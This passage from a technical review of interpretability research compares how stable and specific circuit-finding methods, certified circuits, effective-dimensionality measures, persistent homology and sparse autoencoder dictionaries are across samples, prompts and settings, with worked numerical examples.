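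Wu and colleagues tested CEAP and EAP-IG on four models with up to 2.8 billion parameters. For each task, they drew four samples of 1,000 prompts from about 10,000, found a circuit for each sample, and compared the six pairs of circuits at many sizes. CEAP's circuits overlapped at least as much as EAP-IG's, and often more. The two methods' circuits were about equally faithful, so CEAP did not become more consistent by picking connections unrelated to the task. Wu and colleagues report the gain as curves for each model and prompt type, without an overall figure. They used 200 steps for both methods, whereas Hanna and colleagues had found five enough for EAP-IG. It is not yet known whether CEAP keeps its advantage with so few steps.

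Wu and colleagues also saw the extreme faithfulness values that Miller and colleagues had found on single prompts, but consider them mostly harmless. On one agreement prompt, the faithfulness of a circuit with 31 connections differed from the ideal value of 1 by 0.27, while that of a larger circuit differed by about 80. These extreme values usually come from prompts on which the whole model barely changes its answer, so the calculation divides by a number close to zero. This is a good reason to average over prompts before dividing.

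### Different sentence patterns

Rewording the prompts changes circuits more than resampling the data does. Wu and colleagues generated prompts from templates, such as "The [noun] next to the [nouns]" and "The [nouns] said the [noun]", and identified a circuit separately for each of 1,000 prompts. For subject–verb agreement in GPT-2 small, the templates fell into two groups. Circuits overlapped substantially within a group but hardly at all between groups. The template also affected the circuits in Pythia-160M and for the recipient task.

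This seems to contradict the Jaccard index of 0.80 for paraphrased prompts. Wu and colleagues cite the earlier study as evidence that paraphrasing can change circuits dramatically, but in that study's 2026 version, paraphrasing was the mildest of the three disturbances.

Differences in design can explain much of the conflict. The first study averaged scores over a whole dataset before choosing a circuit, while Wu and colleagues chose a circuit for every prompt. Suppose half of the prompts use one set of connections and half use a completely different set. Two large samples will contain similar shares of each kind of prompt, so their average scores will be similar and their circuits will overlap almost completely. But two prompts picked at random will share no connections half the time. A circuit chosen from average scores can therefore be stable across samples even if no single prompt uses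 all of it.

The studies also differ in coverage and circuit size. The first did not paraphrase the agreement prompts, which produced the near-zero overlap. Its circuits had at most a few hundred connections, and usually far fewer, while Wu and colleagues allowed up to 6,000. A more direct comparison would use the same circuit size in both studies, average the scores within each template, and then measure the overlap between templates.

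Wu and colleagues also describe a case where the difference affected what a circuit did. They found one circuit for a prompt beginning "The senators like to watch television shows and" and another for a prompt beginning "The teachers the parent". The first circuit had 712 connections and the second had 754, with a Jaccard index of 0.13. The table gives the probability of the correct verb forms minus that of the wrong ones.

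| Prompt | Whole model | Its own circuit | The other prompt's circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| senators | 0.35 | 0.34 | 0.26 |
| teachers | 0.12 | 0.07 | −0.22 |

The teachers circuit worked fairly well on the senators prompt, but the senators circuit made the model prefer the wrong verb on the teachers prompt. An engineer who adjusted a circuit found on one kind of sentence could therefore get the opposite of the intended effect on another. This comparison covers only one pair of prompts, so it shows that the problem can occur but not how often.

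Wu and colleagues conclude that a complete circuit for a task may be unattainable, because nobody can test every way of phrasing the task. They hoped that sparse models, which are trained with most of their weights set to zero, would use one circuit for all templates, but they found little evidence of this. On a task about closing quotation marks in computer code, circuits for different templates had an average Jaccard index of 0.37 in an ordinary model and 0.31 in a sparse model of similar quality.

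### Different circuits, same function

Low overlap would matter less if the different circuits did the same thing. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* tests this by running each circuit on the inputs that produced the others. The main task is copying, where the model sees a sequence such as "A B C D … A B C" and has to continue with D. The researchers varied only how common the words were, using four frequency bands and a mixed control group. They ran ACDC on three samples from each of these five groups in each of five Pythia models, which produced 75 circuits.

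Circuits differed between bands and also between samples of the same band. In the largest model, Pythia-1.4B, the average Jaccard index was 0.385 within a band and 0.366 between bands. Only 21% to 27% of connections appeared in all three circuits for a band. Even so, a circuit from one sample was about as accurate on another sample from the same band as on the sample it came from.

To find out what the differing connections do, the researchers started with the core of connections that appeared in all five groups. They added the connections found only in one band and measured how much accuracy improved on that band and on the others:

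transfer efficiency = average improvement on the other groups / improvement on the band itself

A transfer efficiency near 1 means that the supposedly specialised connections help about as much on other bands as on their own. In Pythia-1.4B, they raised accuracy by 0.756 on their own band and 0.733 on the others, for a transfer efficiency of 0.97.

| Model | Overlap within a band | Overlap between bands | Transfer efficiency | Accuracy kept by the strict core |
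|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 0.80 | 0.76 | 81% | 71% |
| Pythia-160M | 0.59 | 0.56 | 93% | 67% |
| Pythia-410M | 0.45 | 0.43 | 96% | 53% |
| Pythia-1B | 0.48 | 0.47 | 94% | 45% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.39 | 0.37 | 97% | 14% |

The last column compares the core with the full circuits. In the largest model, connections found in all five groups (the strict core) keep only 14% of the full circuits' accuracy. But in every model above 70M, connections found in at least three groups recover at least 99% of what the strict core loses. How much the circuits appear to share therefore depends on whether a connection must appear in every group or only in a majority. Redundancy probably explains the difference, since ACDC may keep a different one of several interchangeable connections in each run.

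Successful transfer doesn't prove that two circuits compute the answer the same way, since two different methods could both copy a word. So the researchers also swapped internal activations between prompts from different bands. In the four larger models, the output followed the swapped-in activations at least 94% of the time, and swaps between bands worked as well as swaps within a band.

To check that their tests could detect a real difference, they also trained small transformers on a task in which the first token determines whether the model should look up the answer in the prompt or recall it from memory. In six of these models, separate experiments had confirmed that the two rules relied on different parts of the network. Circuits for different rules had a Jaccard index of 0.21, compared with 0.79 for circuits for the same rule, and the connections specific to one rule gave no benefit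 on the other (a transfer efficiency of −0.06). This control makes the copying result much more convincing.

So a circuit's function can stay the same even when its connections change, at least when only the frequency of the words changes. A smaller replication on subject–verb agreement also found high transfer, between 94% and 99%. But in Pythia-1.4B, copying circuits found on common words were only 72% accurate on rarer words, probably because these circuits were smaller. Those found on rarer words were 92% accurate on common ones.

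The result may not extend to Wu and colleagues' templates, which change the sentence structure. A model could plausibly find the subject of "The teachers the parent" differently from the subject of a simple sentence, and the failed transfer suggests that it does. Running every template's circuit on every other template would show whether that failure is typical.

The result also doesn't show that all of the instability in the first study is harmless. The Pythia circuits, apart from a few in the smallest model, kept at least 80% of the model's accuracy. In the first study, however, the bootstrap circuits for the agreement task in Llama-3.2-1B gave a different answer from the whole model on 80% of prompts. Because these circuits mostly failed to reproduce the model's behaviour, they can't be treated as different ways of performing the same function.

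### Consistent but not specific

Circuits can also be stable for an uninteresting reason. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, examined six tasks in five models, from addition to school science questions. They found a circuit for each of 1,000 examples per task, keeping the top 10% of units by score. The units were either whole components (attention heads and blocks of neurons) or single neurons. The task's circuit, S, consists of the units that appear in at least half of the individual circuits. Consistency is the average share of each individual circuit Cᵢ that belongs to S:

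reuse = average of |S ∩ Cᵢ| / |Cᵢ|

To measure specificity, they set a circuit's activations to zero and recorded the drop in accuracy:

specificity gap = drop from removing the task's own circuit − average drop from removing other tasks' circuits

They ran everything with two scoring methods, EAP-IG and relevance patching (RelP). RelP replaces the gradient with a signal passed back through the network layer by layer.

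| Units and method | Median reuse | Specificity gap (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Components, EAP-IG | 88.6% | 0.7 |
| Components, RelP | 78.4% | 5.4 |
| Neurons, EAP-IG | 3.9% | 29.4 |
| Neurons, RelP | 4.5% | 26.8 |

The component circuits are very consistent, but removing the circuit for one task, such as addition, may harm a second task about as much as removing the second task's own circuit. In Llama-3.2-3B, all six EAP-IG circuits shared 17 components, 14 of which were blocks of neurons. These blocks probably do work that almost any task needs, so finding them every time reveals little about how the model adds numbers.

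The neuron circuits have the opposite problem. Removing them mostly harms the intended task, but few of the same neurons recur from one example to the next. The exception is the recipient task, where removing the neuron circuit did not affect accuracy. Li and Subramani also tried sparse autoencoder features in one model, which behaved much like neurons.

The reuse figures depend on what counts as recurring. With EAP-IG, average reuse of components falls to 60.8% when a component must appear in 85% of the individual circuits, and to 38.5% when it must appear in all of them. Components are still reused far more than neurons, whose reuse is close to zero by the 85% level.

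In one comparison, the scoring method affected the circuit more than the task did. EAP-IG and RelP circuits for the same task had an average Jaccard index of 0.23 at the component level, while EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks had an index of 0.56. Overlap between two tasks' circuits is therefore weak evidence that the tasks share a mechanism, unless it is clearly larger than the overlap between unrelated tasks with the same method.

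### Circuits with a guarantee

Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, take a different approach and build stability into the search. Their procedure works with any method that turns a dataset into a circuit:

1. Delete each example from the dataset at random with probability p, and find a circuit using whatever is left.
2. Repeat this 1,000 times and count how often each component appears in the circuit.
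3. Include a component if its true frequency is above a threshold τ, such as 0.95, and exclude it if the frequency is below 1 − τ. A statistical test has to support the decision, with at most a 0.1% chance of any mistake across all components.
4. Abstain on every other component, and leave it out of the final circuit.

The guarantee covers up to r changes to the dataset, where a change adds, removes or replaces one example:

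r = ⌊log(1.5 − τ) / log p⌋

The brackets mean rounding down. To derive the formula, suppose r examples change. Random deletion removes all of them in a share pʳ of the runs, so those runs produce the same circuit as before. A component's frequency can therefore fall by at most 1 − pʳ. If the frequency started above τ, it stays above one half as long as pʳ is at least 1.5 − τ. Solving for r gives the formula.

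For image classifiers, Anani and colleagues used p = 0.6 and τ = 0.95. At worst, one change lowers a component's frequency from 0.95 to 0.55, which is still a majority, but two changes lower it to 0.31. The guarantee therefore covers one changed image in a set of 50.

According to the theorem, the decision to include a component stays the same after any permitted change, but the proof only shows that the component keeps its majority. This rules out a switch from "include" to "exclude", but not a switch to "abstain". If the component's frequency fell from 0.95 to 0.55, for example, a new run of the procedure would abstain, and the component would disappear from the circuit.

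The language experiments on GPT-2 small have much larger guarantees, covering up to 59 changes in a set of 100 prompts. Guarantees this large require p = 0.99, so each run keeps only one prompt on average. The certified circuit then consists roughly of the connections that the method selects for almost every prompt when run on that prompt alone. This circuit is close to Li and Subramani's consensus circuit with a strict threshold, and it would leave out any connection that only some templates use.

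The circuits performed well in Anani and colleagues' tests. The table compares them with ordinary circuits from the same base methods, each at the size that gave the highest accuracy.

| Test | Ordinary: accuracy | Ordinary: share kept | Certified: accuracy | Certified: share kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet photographs | 83% | 70% | 95% | 34% |
| ImageNet-A (unusually hard photographs) | 60% | 40% | 94% | 34% |
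| Recipient task, GPT-2 small | 100% | 30% | 100% | 13% |
| Later-year task, GPT-2 small | 100% | 4% | 100% | 1% |

In one example, the certified circuit for digital watches kept neurons that respond to watch faces and abstained on neurons that respond to hands and wrists. This is desirable because hands appear in only some photographs of watches.

The image accuracies are harder to interpret because Anani and colleagues tested each class's circuit only on images of that class. A circuit that labelled every image "crocodile" would score 100% on crocodiles. On ImageNet-A, the whole network classified only 7% of images correctly, compared with 94% for the certified circuits, so the circuits clearly favour their class but don't behave like the network they came from.

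The procedure takes only about 2.4 times as long as a single run of the base method because it reuses most of the calculations. But someone still has to choose p, τ and the base method's settings, and for the language tasks Anani and colleagues chose the p and τ that gave the highest accuracy. The guarantee also covers only changes to the dataset. EAP-IG and RelP circuits overlap so little that two analysts, one using each method, could both certify a circuit for the same behaviour and still disagree about most of its components.

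## Can structure be summarised without discarding weak parts?

Researchers can measure how concentrated a behaviour is, or how many directions a layer uses, with a single number computed from all the values, without deciding which parts to drop. Disagreements about which components belong in a circuit matter less to researchers who only want these measures. To keep more detail, they can record how the parts of a network join up as the cut-off falls from its highest value to zero.

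### Effective counts

Let p₁, p₂, … be shares that add up to 1. The two most common effective counts are:

participation ratio = 1 / Σ pᵢ²

effective rank = exp(−Σ pᵢ log pᵢ)

Both formulas give n when n parts have equal shares, and 1 when one part has everything. For the six components with shares of 0.40, 0.25, 0.15, 0.10, 0.06 and 0.04, the participation ratio is 1/0.2602, or 3.84, and the effective rank is exp(1.525), or 4.60. The participation ratio is lower because squaring shrinks small shares by a larger factor than large ones.

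Both formulas belong to a larger family:

N(q) = (Σ pᵢ^q)^(1/(1−q))

At q = 0 all six parts count fully, so the effective count is 6. As q approaches 1 the formula becomes the effective rank, and at q = 2 it is the participation ratio. For very large q only the largest share, 0.40, matters, and the count approaches 1/0.40, or 2.5. So an analyst who replaces a cut-off with an effective count still has to choose how much the weak parts matter.

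Both measures have the advantage that small changes in the shares affect them only slightly. When the fifth share falls to 0.049, just below the first analyst's cut-off, the participation ratio drops only from 3.84 to 3.78, and the effective rank from 4.60 to 4.53. But neither number identifies the components, so two networks with the same effective count could rely on completely different parts.

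### Counting the directions in a layer

Researchers mostly use effective counts to measure how many directions a layer's activations occupy. Each input gives one point in a space with one axis per neuron. The analyst finds the perpendicular directions along which these points vary independently, and the variance along each direction is an eigenvalue, λ. Dividing each eigenvalue by the total gives the shares, so the participation ratio becomes:

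γ = (Σ λᵢ)² / Σ λᵢ²

*Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples* (Chun, Canatar and colleagues, 2025) describes γ as a soft count of the nonzero eigenvalues. If 50 eigenvalues are equal and the rest are zero, γ = 50. Adding one tiny eigenvalue raises the ordinary rank to 51 but hardly changes γ.

The effective rank is often computed from singular values instead, which are proportional to the square roots of the eigenvalues. Taking square roots makes the shares more equal. If the six shares above were variances along six directions, the effective rank computed from singular values would be 5.56 rather than 4.60.

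Participation ratio and effective rank can differ widely in a wide layer. If a layer has 768 directions, with one singular value of 30 and the other 767 all equal to 1, its participation ratio is 3.4 and its effective rank is 701, or 91% of the maximum. An analyst could therefore describe the layer as almost one-dimensional or nearly full, depending on the measure used.

Neither formula solves the rescaling problem. If an analyst rescales one ReLU neuron by 1,000, that neuron accounts for nearly all the variance and the participation ratio falls towards 1. Analysts can standardise each neuron first, but then a neuron that barely varies counts as much as one that varies a lot.

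### Small samples make a layer look simpler

The participation ratio also depends on how much data the analyst collects. For P inputs and Q recorded neurons, Chun and colleagues derive this approximation for the usual estimate:

1/γ(estimated) ≈ 1/P + 1/Q + 1/γ(true)

This approximation assumes that P, Q and γ are large and that responses have a similar overall size across inputs and across neurons. If the true value is 50 and the analyst records 100 neurons, 200 inputs give an estimate of about 29, while 50 inputs give 20. Two analysts using the same formula could therefore get different answers for the same network.

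The bias comes from comparing inputs with themselves. The denominator of the participation ratio is equivalent to the average overlap between the activations of two inputs, taken over all pairs. In a sample of P inputs, one pair in P is an input paired with itself, and such pairs overlap as much as possible. This inflates the denominator and lowers the estimate. Neurons paired with themselves have the same effect.

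Chun and colleagues' correction leaves out these self-pairs and adjusts the numerator in a similar way. A small bias remains because the ratio of two unbiased estimates is not unbiased. In artificial data with a true value of 50, the corrected estimate stayed close to 50 over a wide range of sample sizes. In recordings from mouse, monkey and human brains, it changed less with sample size than the alternatives did.

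They also tested the correction on a Llama 3 model, using 483 sentences in each of nine languages. With a tenth of the sentences, the uncorrected participation ratio can't exceed 47, because 48 points span at most 47 directions around their average. The uncorrected estimates were much too low but showed the same broad pattern of dimensionality rising towards the middle layers and then falling. Comparing layers measured on the same sentences is therefore safer than quoting the figure for any one layer.

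An analyst who can record every neuron only has to correct for the number of inputs. The correction doesn't account for the kind of input, which the analyst must still choose. A sample of translated sentences gives an estimate of the dimensionality for sentences of that kind, and computer code might give a different estimate however many examples are used.

### Attention outputs use fewer directions

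*Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026) avoided most of the sampling problem by collecting 10 million activation vectors for each measurement. It compared the residual stream, what the attention heads add to it, and what the blocks of neurons add to it. The table gives results for Llama-3.1-8B, which has 4,096 dimensions.

| Measure | Attention outputs | Neuron-block outputs | Residual stream |
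|---|---|---|---|
| Effective rank, as a share of all dimensions | about 60% | about 90% | about 90% |
| Singular values above 1% of the largest | 74.7% | 100% | 100% |
| Dimensions needed to recover 99% of the loss | 39.1% | 95.3% | 96.9% |

For the last row, they removed the activations, added directions back starting with the strongest, and measured how much of the resulting increase in the model's loss this reversed. The last two rows both use a cut-off, and all three rows give different figures for the attention outputs. But attention outputs have the lowest figure in every row, and the same gap in effective rank appeared in other model families and datasets. The claim that attention writes to fewer directions than the neuron blocks do is therefore much better supported than any particular percentage.

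Wang and colleagues traced much of the effect to the matrix that combines the heads' outputs, which compresses them further. The finding also helped reduce dead features, which never activate and tend to be common in sparse autoencoders trained on attention outputs. Starting the features in the directions that the activations occupy, together with a different optimiser, cut their share from 87% to below 1% in a dictionary of a million. This improvement is better evidence that the measurement describes something real than agreement between formulas would be.

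Oskin (2026), in *Off-Axis, On Purpose*, found far lower values with the participation ratio. In 12-layer models the size of GPT-2 small, the 768-dimensional residual stream had roughly ten effective dimensions in the middle layers and at least 70 at the end. The middle-layer figure is about 1% of the width, compared with Wang and colleagues' 90%. The models and training data differ, but the difference in formulas could account for most of the gap, as it did in the imaginary layer with one large singular value.

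Oskin also used the participation ratio to detect changes inside a model. Training every layer to point towards the model's final prediction cut the effective count in the earlier layers from about 25 to 14, but the models' scores on text prediction, word completion and grammar stayed within the normal range. In another experiment, inserting a fixed rotation between two layers roughly doubled the count, again without changing quality. The measure could therefore help an engineer notice that a model has changed internally, but not decide which version is better.

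The averages exclude failed training runs, including four of the nine ordinary runs. Oskin identified failures partly by their very low participation ratios, so the averages depend to some extent on that screening.

### Comparing tasks instead of counting parts

An effective count summarises one list of scores. To find out whether two tasks use the same neurons, researchers have to compare two lists, and they usually go back to using a cut-off to do it.

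*Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* examines whether models separate different kinds of thinking as the human brain does. The researchers tested six models, with 24 to 123 billion parameters, on 46 tasks in language, formal reasoning, physical reasoning and social reasoning. They used attribution patching to score every neuron on each task, selected the highest-scoring neurons, and calculated the Jaccard index between the selections for each pair of tasks. The table also gives the overlap expected between two random selections of the same size.

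| Neurons selected | Overlap within a domain | Overlap across domains | Ratio | Random overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| top 0.05% | 12.8% | 2.4% | 5.4 | 0.03% |
| top 0.1% | 12.9% | 3.0% | 4.3 | 0.05% |
| top 1% | 9.8% | 4.7% | 2.1 | 0.5% |
| top 5% | 14.1% | 10.2% | 1.4 | 2.6% |

At the main cut-off of 0.1%, tasks in the same domain shared more neurons than tasks in different domains in all six models. The effect therefore holds across the models and cut-offs tested, but its size varies with both.

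The researchers suggest that the ratio falls as the cut-off loosens because lower-scoring neurons may be less specialised and because larger sets overlap more by chance. Chance seems to explain little of the fall. Subtracting the random overlap at the loosest cut-off leaves 11.5% within domains and 7.6% across them, which raises the ratio only from 1.4 to 1.5. The true chance overlap is probably somewhat higher, because important neurons are concentrated in the middle and later layers, but the weaker neurons still appear to be more widely shared.

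A causal test in Qwen2.5-32B had more complicated results. The researchers replaced the activations of one task's top neurons with values from altered inputs and measured how much accuracy fell on other tasks.

| Neurons replaced | Loss within the domain (points) | Loss in other domains (points) | Ratio | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| top 0.05% | 15.0 | 1.2 | 12.9 | 13.8 |
| top 0.1% | 18.3 | 2.0 | 9.0 | 16.3 |
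| top 1% | 29.0 | 6.2 | 4.7 | 22.8 |
| top 5% | 43.0 | 16.6 | 2.6 | 26.4 |

As the cut-off loosens, the ratio falls but the difference rises, so whether specialisation appears to weaken or strengthen depends on which summary the analyst uses. The amount of damage also depends on the replacement values. Replacing the top 0.1% of language neurons with values from altered inputs lowered scores on other language tasks by 19.6 points, compared with 6.2 for averages and 8.5 for zeros. In all three cases, the damage was greater within the domain than outside it.

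The evidence is weakest for social reasoning, where the causal effect averaged across models fell just short of statistical significance. GPT-2, which can't do the reasoning tasks, separated language from everything else but didn't separate the three kinds of reasoning. This suggests that the finer divisions in the other models don't come only from differences in vocabulary.

The study could also have compared the full lists of scores. If a and b are two tasks' positive scores, scaled so that each list adds up to 1, a weighted version of the Jaccard index is:

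J(a, b) = Σ min(aᵢ, bᵢ) / Σ max(aᵢ, bᵢ)

This measure equals the size of the overlap summed over all cut-offs, divided by the size of the union summed over the same cut-offs. It would give one figure per pair of tasks, but it would also require choosing a scaling.

### A record of every cut-off

Persistent homology, the method behind HOLE, keeps more information than a single number does and can record loops as well as how clusters merge. *Functional Connectivity Graph Neural Networks* (Li, Yi and Songdechakraiwut, 2025) uses a version for weighted graphs, in which points are joined by connections of different strengths.

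Consider four points with connections AB = 0.9, BC = 0.7, AC = 0.6, CD = 0.4, BD = 0.2 and AD = 0.1. At a cut-off of 1 there are no connections. As the cut-off falls, the connections appear one at a time:

| Cut-off | New connection | Effect | Separate parts | Independent loops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | four isolated points | 4 | 0 |
| 0.9 | AB | A and B merge | 3 | 0 |
| 0.7 | BC | C joins them | 2 | 0 |
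| 0.6 | AC | a loop closes | 2 | 1 |
| 0.4 | CD | D joins | 1 | 1 |
| 0.2 | BD | a loop closes | 1 | 2 |
| 0.1 | AD | a loop closes | 1 | 3 |

Each connection either merges two parts or closes a loop. The full record is therefore two lists, with merges at 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4 and loops at 0.6, 0.2 and 0.1. Computing it takes little more than sorting the connections by strength. An analyst who used only a cut-off of 0.5 would report two parts and one loop, and miss that D joins at 0.4.

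The merge list still omits some of the structure. For example, a chain A–B–C–D and a star centred on B have the same merge list if their three connections have the same strengths. Someone who needs to know which components work together also has to keep the names of the points.

Researchers usually treat features that last over a long range of cut-offs as real structure and short-lived ones as noise. In the example, the division between D and the other three points lasts from 0.7 to 0.4, longer than any other division into several parts. But an analyst who wants a list of real features has to choose how long a feature must last to count, which is another cut-off.

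### The stability theorem

The main mathematical argument for persistent homology is a stability theorem. If each connection's weight changes by at most ε, each entry in the record moves by at most ε.

Merges shift by at most ε. Every connection present at cut-off τ before the change is still present at τ − ε after it, so the new graph has no more parts at τ − ε than the old graph had at τ. No merge can therefore come more than ε later. Swapping the two graphs in this argument shows that none can come more than ε earlier.

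If BC weakens from 0.7 to 0.58, for example, C joins through AC at 0.6, and BC closes the loop at 0.58. The merge has moved by 0.10 and the loop by 0.02, both less than the 0.12 change in BC. At a fixed cut-off of 0.65, the same change would increase the number of parts from two to three. The theorem limits how far the values in the record can move, but different connections can produce those values, as here, where AC and BC have swapped roles.

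The theorem is also less useful for single-number summaries of the record. If 1,000 entries each change by ε, their total can change by 1,000ε, and the square root of the sum of their squares can change by about 32ε. A tiny change can create many short-lived loops in activation data, so ε does not limit how much a count of loops can change. The theorem does not cover a new sample of inputs either, which may include points unlike any in the old one.

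### Persistent homology of weights

Rieck, Togninalli and colleagues (2018), in *Neural Persistence*, applied the idea to a network's weights, without running any inputs. They take absolute values, divide them by the largest weight in the network, and record the merges in each layer as the cut-off falls from 1. If the merges happen at w₁, w₂, …, the layer's neural persistence is:

NP = (Σ (1 − wᵢ)^p)^(1/p)

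A high value means many neurons join the rest only through connections much weaker than the strongest one. Rieck and colleagues also divide by the highest possible value to compare layers of different sizes.

For p = 2, the four-point graph has a value of 0.60 before that last step. Doubling AB from 0.9 to 1.8 raises it to 0.99, because every other weight is now half as large relative to the maximum. Dividing by the largest weight ensures that multiplying all the weights by the same number doesn't change the result, but it also makes the result depend heavily on one connection. Rescaling a single ReLU neuron can still change the result without changing what the network computes.

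In small networks trained to recognise handwritten digits, neural persistence clearly distinguished trained networks from random matrices. Networks whose training had failed had similar values to random ones. Rieck and colleagues also used the measure to decide when to stop training. This required no validation data, and accuracy was similar to that of the usual method. These early results came from fully connected networks far simpler than a transformer.

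### Unfamiliar inputs

Multiplying each weight by the activation that passes through it makes the merge record depend on the input. Yeh and Yang (2025) did this in *Uncertainty of Network Topology with Applications to Out-of-Distribution Detection*, using small image classifiers whose weights are probability distributions rather than fixed numbers. They drew the weights 30 times, computed the merge record for each draw, and measured how much the records varied. If this variation is distributed differently for a new set of images than for the training images, the new images are probably unfamiliar.

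Yeh and Yang trained one classifier on house numbers, one on handwritten digits and one on clothing, then compared each with unfamiliar image sets. All nine comparisons had p-values of 0.026 or lower, which is below their cut-off of 0.05, but they describe the highest, from photographs shown to the house-number network, as a miss. The clothing network also came close to a false alarm on ordinary clothing images, with a p-value of 0.053. The test compares whole sets of images, so it can't show whether a particular image is unfamiliar.

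Yeh and Yang also give a stability guarantee. A layer's record moves by at most A times the largest change in the layer's inputs, where A is the largest sum of absolute weights going into any neuron. These constants multiply from layer to layer, so the guarantee can become very loose. If A is 10 in each of three layers, the bound allows the last record to move 1,000 times as far as the original input.

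### Choosing the distance and the summary

Most studies of activations start with points rather than a graph, so the analyst has to choose a distance. For example, among the activation vectors (1, 0), (10, 0) and (0, 1), the first is much closer to the third than to the second by Euclidean distance. By cosine distance, which compares only directions, the first and second are identical. The choice of distance therefore determines which points merge first, and the stability theorem applies only once the distance has been chosen.

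For HOLE, Athreya and Rosen chose cosine distance by default and also offer several alternatives. They ran an image transformer on 200 pictures from ten classes and looked for the layer at which pictures of the same class group together. To choose which cut-off to display, they scored the groups at every cut-off:

score = 0.7 × purity + 0.3 × homogeneity

Purity is the share of pictures that belong to the most common class in their group. Homogeneity is the share of pictures that are in the group containing the most pictures of their class. Homogeneity was close to 0.05 in the early layers, then rose to 0.77 in layer 10 and 0.87 in layer 11.

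The weights affect this result. If every picture is in its own group, purity is 1 and homogeneity is 0.05, for a score of 0.715. If all the pictures are in one group, purity is 0.1 and homogeneity is 1, for a score of 0.37. With equal weights, the single group would score higher, at 0.55 against 0.525. The low homogeneity in early layers may therefore come partly from a formula that scores isolated pictures above one large group. The finding for the last layer is more convincing, because repeating the analysis with ten different samples of pictures always gave nine or ten main groups for the ten classes.

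HOLE also detected damage that barely affected accuracy. Storing the network's weights with less precision lowered accuracy from 96% to 94%, while homogeneity in layer 10 fell from 0.71 to 0.61. Athreya and Rosen acknowledge that following merges alone is equivalent to single-linkage clustering, a much older method. Persistent homology mostly adds the use of the whole range of cut-offs here, and the theorem that goes with it.

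The list of loops also depends on whether triangles are filled in. Li and colleagues' version counts every loop in the graph. Most studies of activations use a version that fills in a triangle as soon as all three sides are present. In the four-point example, this fills every loop the moment it closes, so the list of three loops becomes empty.

### Large language models

Studies of language models differ in what they treat as a point. *TIPS* (2026) uses the tokens of a single question, after reducing the number of dimensions. *Epistemic Observability in Language Models* (2026) uses attention heads from the last 15 layers, each represented by its full table of attention weights. Both use Euclidean distance, but their numbers aren't comparable because the points represent different things.

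Malhotra, Ambadkar and colleagues (2026) ran the most thorough test with controls in *Tracking Representation Dynamics in Large Language Models with Persistent Homology*. They fine-tuned four models with 1 to 7 billion parameters to be helpful, harmless or both. At each stage they ran the same 750 prompts, treated the activations at each prompt's last token as a point, and summarised the merges and loops among these points in 41 numbers. They also measured directly how much the record of loops changed from one stage to the next.

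Most of the movement came early in training. In a test of whether this was chance, the real order of the stages had more early movement than shuffled orders in 11 of 12 combinations of model and training goal. The same early peak appeared with different random seeds in the three models that were retrained. In Gemma-3-1B it came near step 20 for every seed and goal.

Simpler measures also showed the peak. The points' average position, total variance and average distance from one another all changed quickly at the start. Unlike these measures, the record of loops kept changing afterwards, which Malhotra and colleagues interpret as continuing reorganisation. Small random movements of individual points could produce the same pattern, because they mostly cancel out in an average of 750 points but can still disturb many small loops. Adding random movements of the same size to a finished model's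 activations would show how much of the later change they explain.

The internal changes didn't always show up in behaviour. The three models without earlier instruction training refused around 2–3% of harmful prompts throughout, even as the record changed. The three training goals also changed the record in similar directions, differing mainly in the size of the change. An auditor could therefore use the method to detect that fine-tuning had changed a model, but would find it harder to tell what the fine-tuning was for.

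Work on larger models is scarce. *What are you sinking?* (2025) reports persistence values for three Pythia models, the largest with 12 billion parameters. The starting value fell from 0.1825 to 0.1671 as model size increased, a change of about 8%, which is too small to establish a trend from three models. Repeating Malhotra and colleagues' analysis with cosine distance would be a good next step before looking for the early peak in a much larger model. It would take little compute and would show whether the peak depends on the choice of distance.

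## Do learned dictionaries find the same features twice?

Effective counts estimate how many directions a layer uses, but they don't identify the directions. To find them, researchers mostly use sparse autoencoders, which each learn a dictionary of features. If the features belong to the network, a second autoencoder trained with a different random seed should learn them too.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

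For an activation vector h, an encoder computes how strongly each feature is active, and a decoder adds the features back together:

z = σ(W_enc h + b_enc)

ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec

Here z lists the strengths of the features, most of which are zero, and ĥ is the reconstruction. Each column of W_dec is the direction of one feature, usually scaled to length 1. Training minimises

loss = ‖h − ĥ‖² + α Σ zᵢ

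The first term penalises poor reconstruction and the second penalises using many features, with α as the penalty weight. The dictionary usually has far more features than h has dimensions, so without sparsity many different sums could reproduce the same activation. Even with sparsity, some features can't be recovered. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on deep learning theory, points out that if two features always occur together, no method based only on reconstruction can reliably separate them without further assumptions.

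The analyst has to choose the dictionary size, the amount of training data, the random seed and a rule for which features are active. The oldest rule combines ReLU with the penalty above. TopK drops the penalty and keeps only the k strongest features for each token. JumpReLU learns a separate threshold for every feature.

### How size and sparsity change the features

Suppose a layer represents dogs as (1, 0.3) and cats as (1, −0.3). A dictionary with one feature would learn the shared direction (1, 0), "pet", and leave a squared error of 0.09 for each animal. With two features, it can learn one for dogs and one for cats and remove the error. With three, it could keep "pet" and add a feature for each difference, but the feature strengths would then add up to 1.3 for each animal, compared with 1.04 when each animal has its own feature. The penalty on total feature strength therefore favours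 separate dog and cat features.

Researchers call this feature splitting. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) describes a related problem from earlier work, in which a specific feature can displace a general one. For example, a feature for the token "lion" may stop the feature for words that start with L from activating on "lion". An analyst who finds no "pet" feature in a large dictionary therefore can't conclude that the network lacks that concept.

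*Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (Jedryszek and Crook, 2026) cites evidence that features are also highly sensitive to the limit on how many can be active at once. If the limit is too low, a dictionary may have to merge things that often occur together, such as "brown" and "dog", into one feature. If it is too high, many different dictionaries reconstruct the activations well, and little in training favors the right one.

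### Measuring agreement between two dictionaries

Researchers compare two features by cosine similarity, which is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. Each run lists its features in an arbitrary order, so researchers first have to pair the features from one run with those from the other. The Hungarian algorithm finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest total similarity. A faster method pairs each feature with its nearest neighbour in the other dictionary, even if several features share a neighbour.

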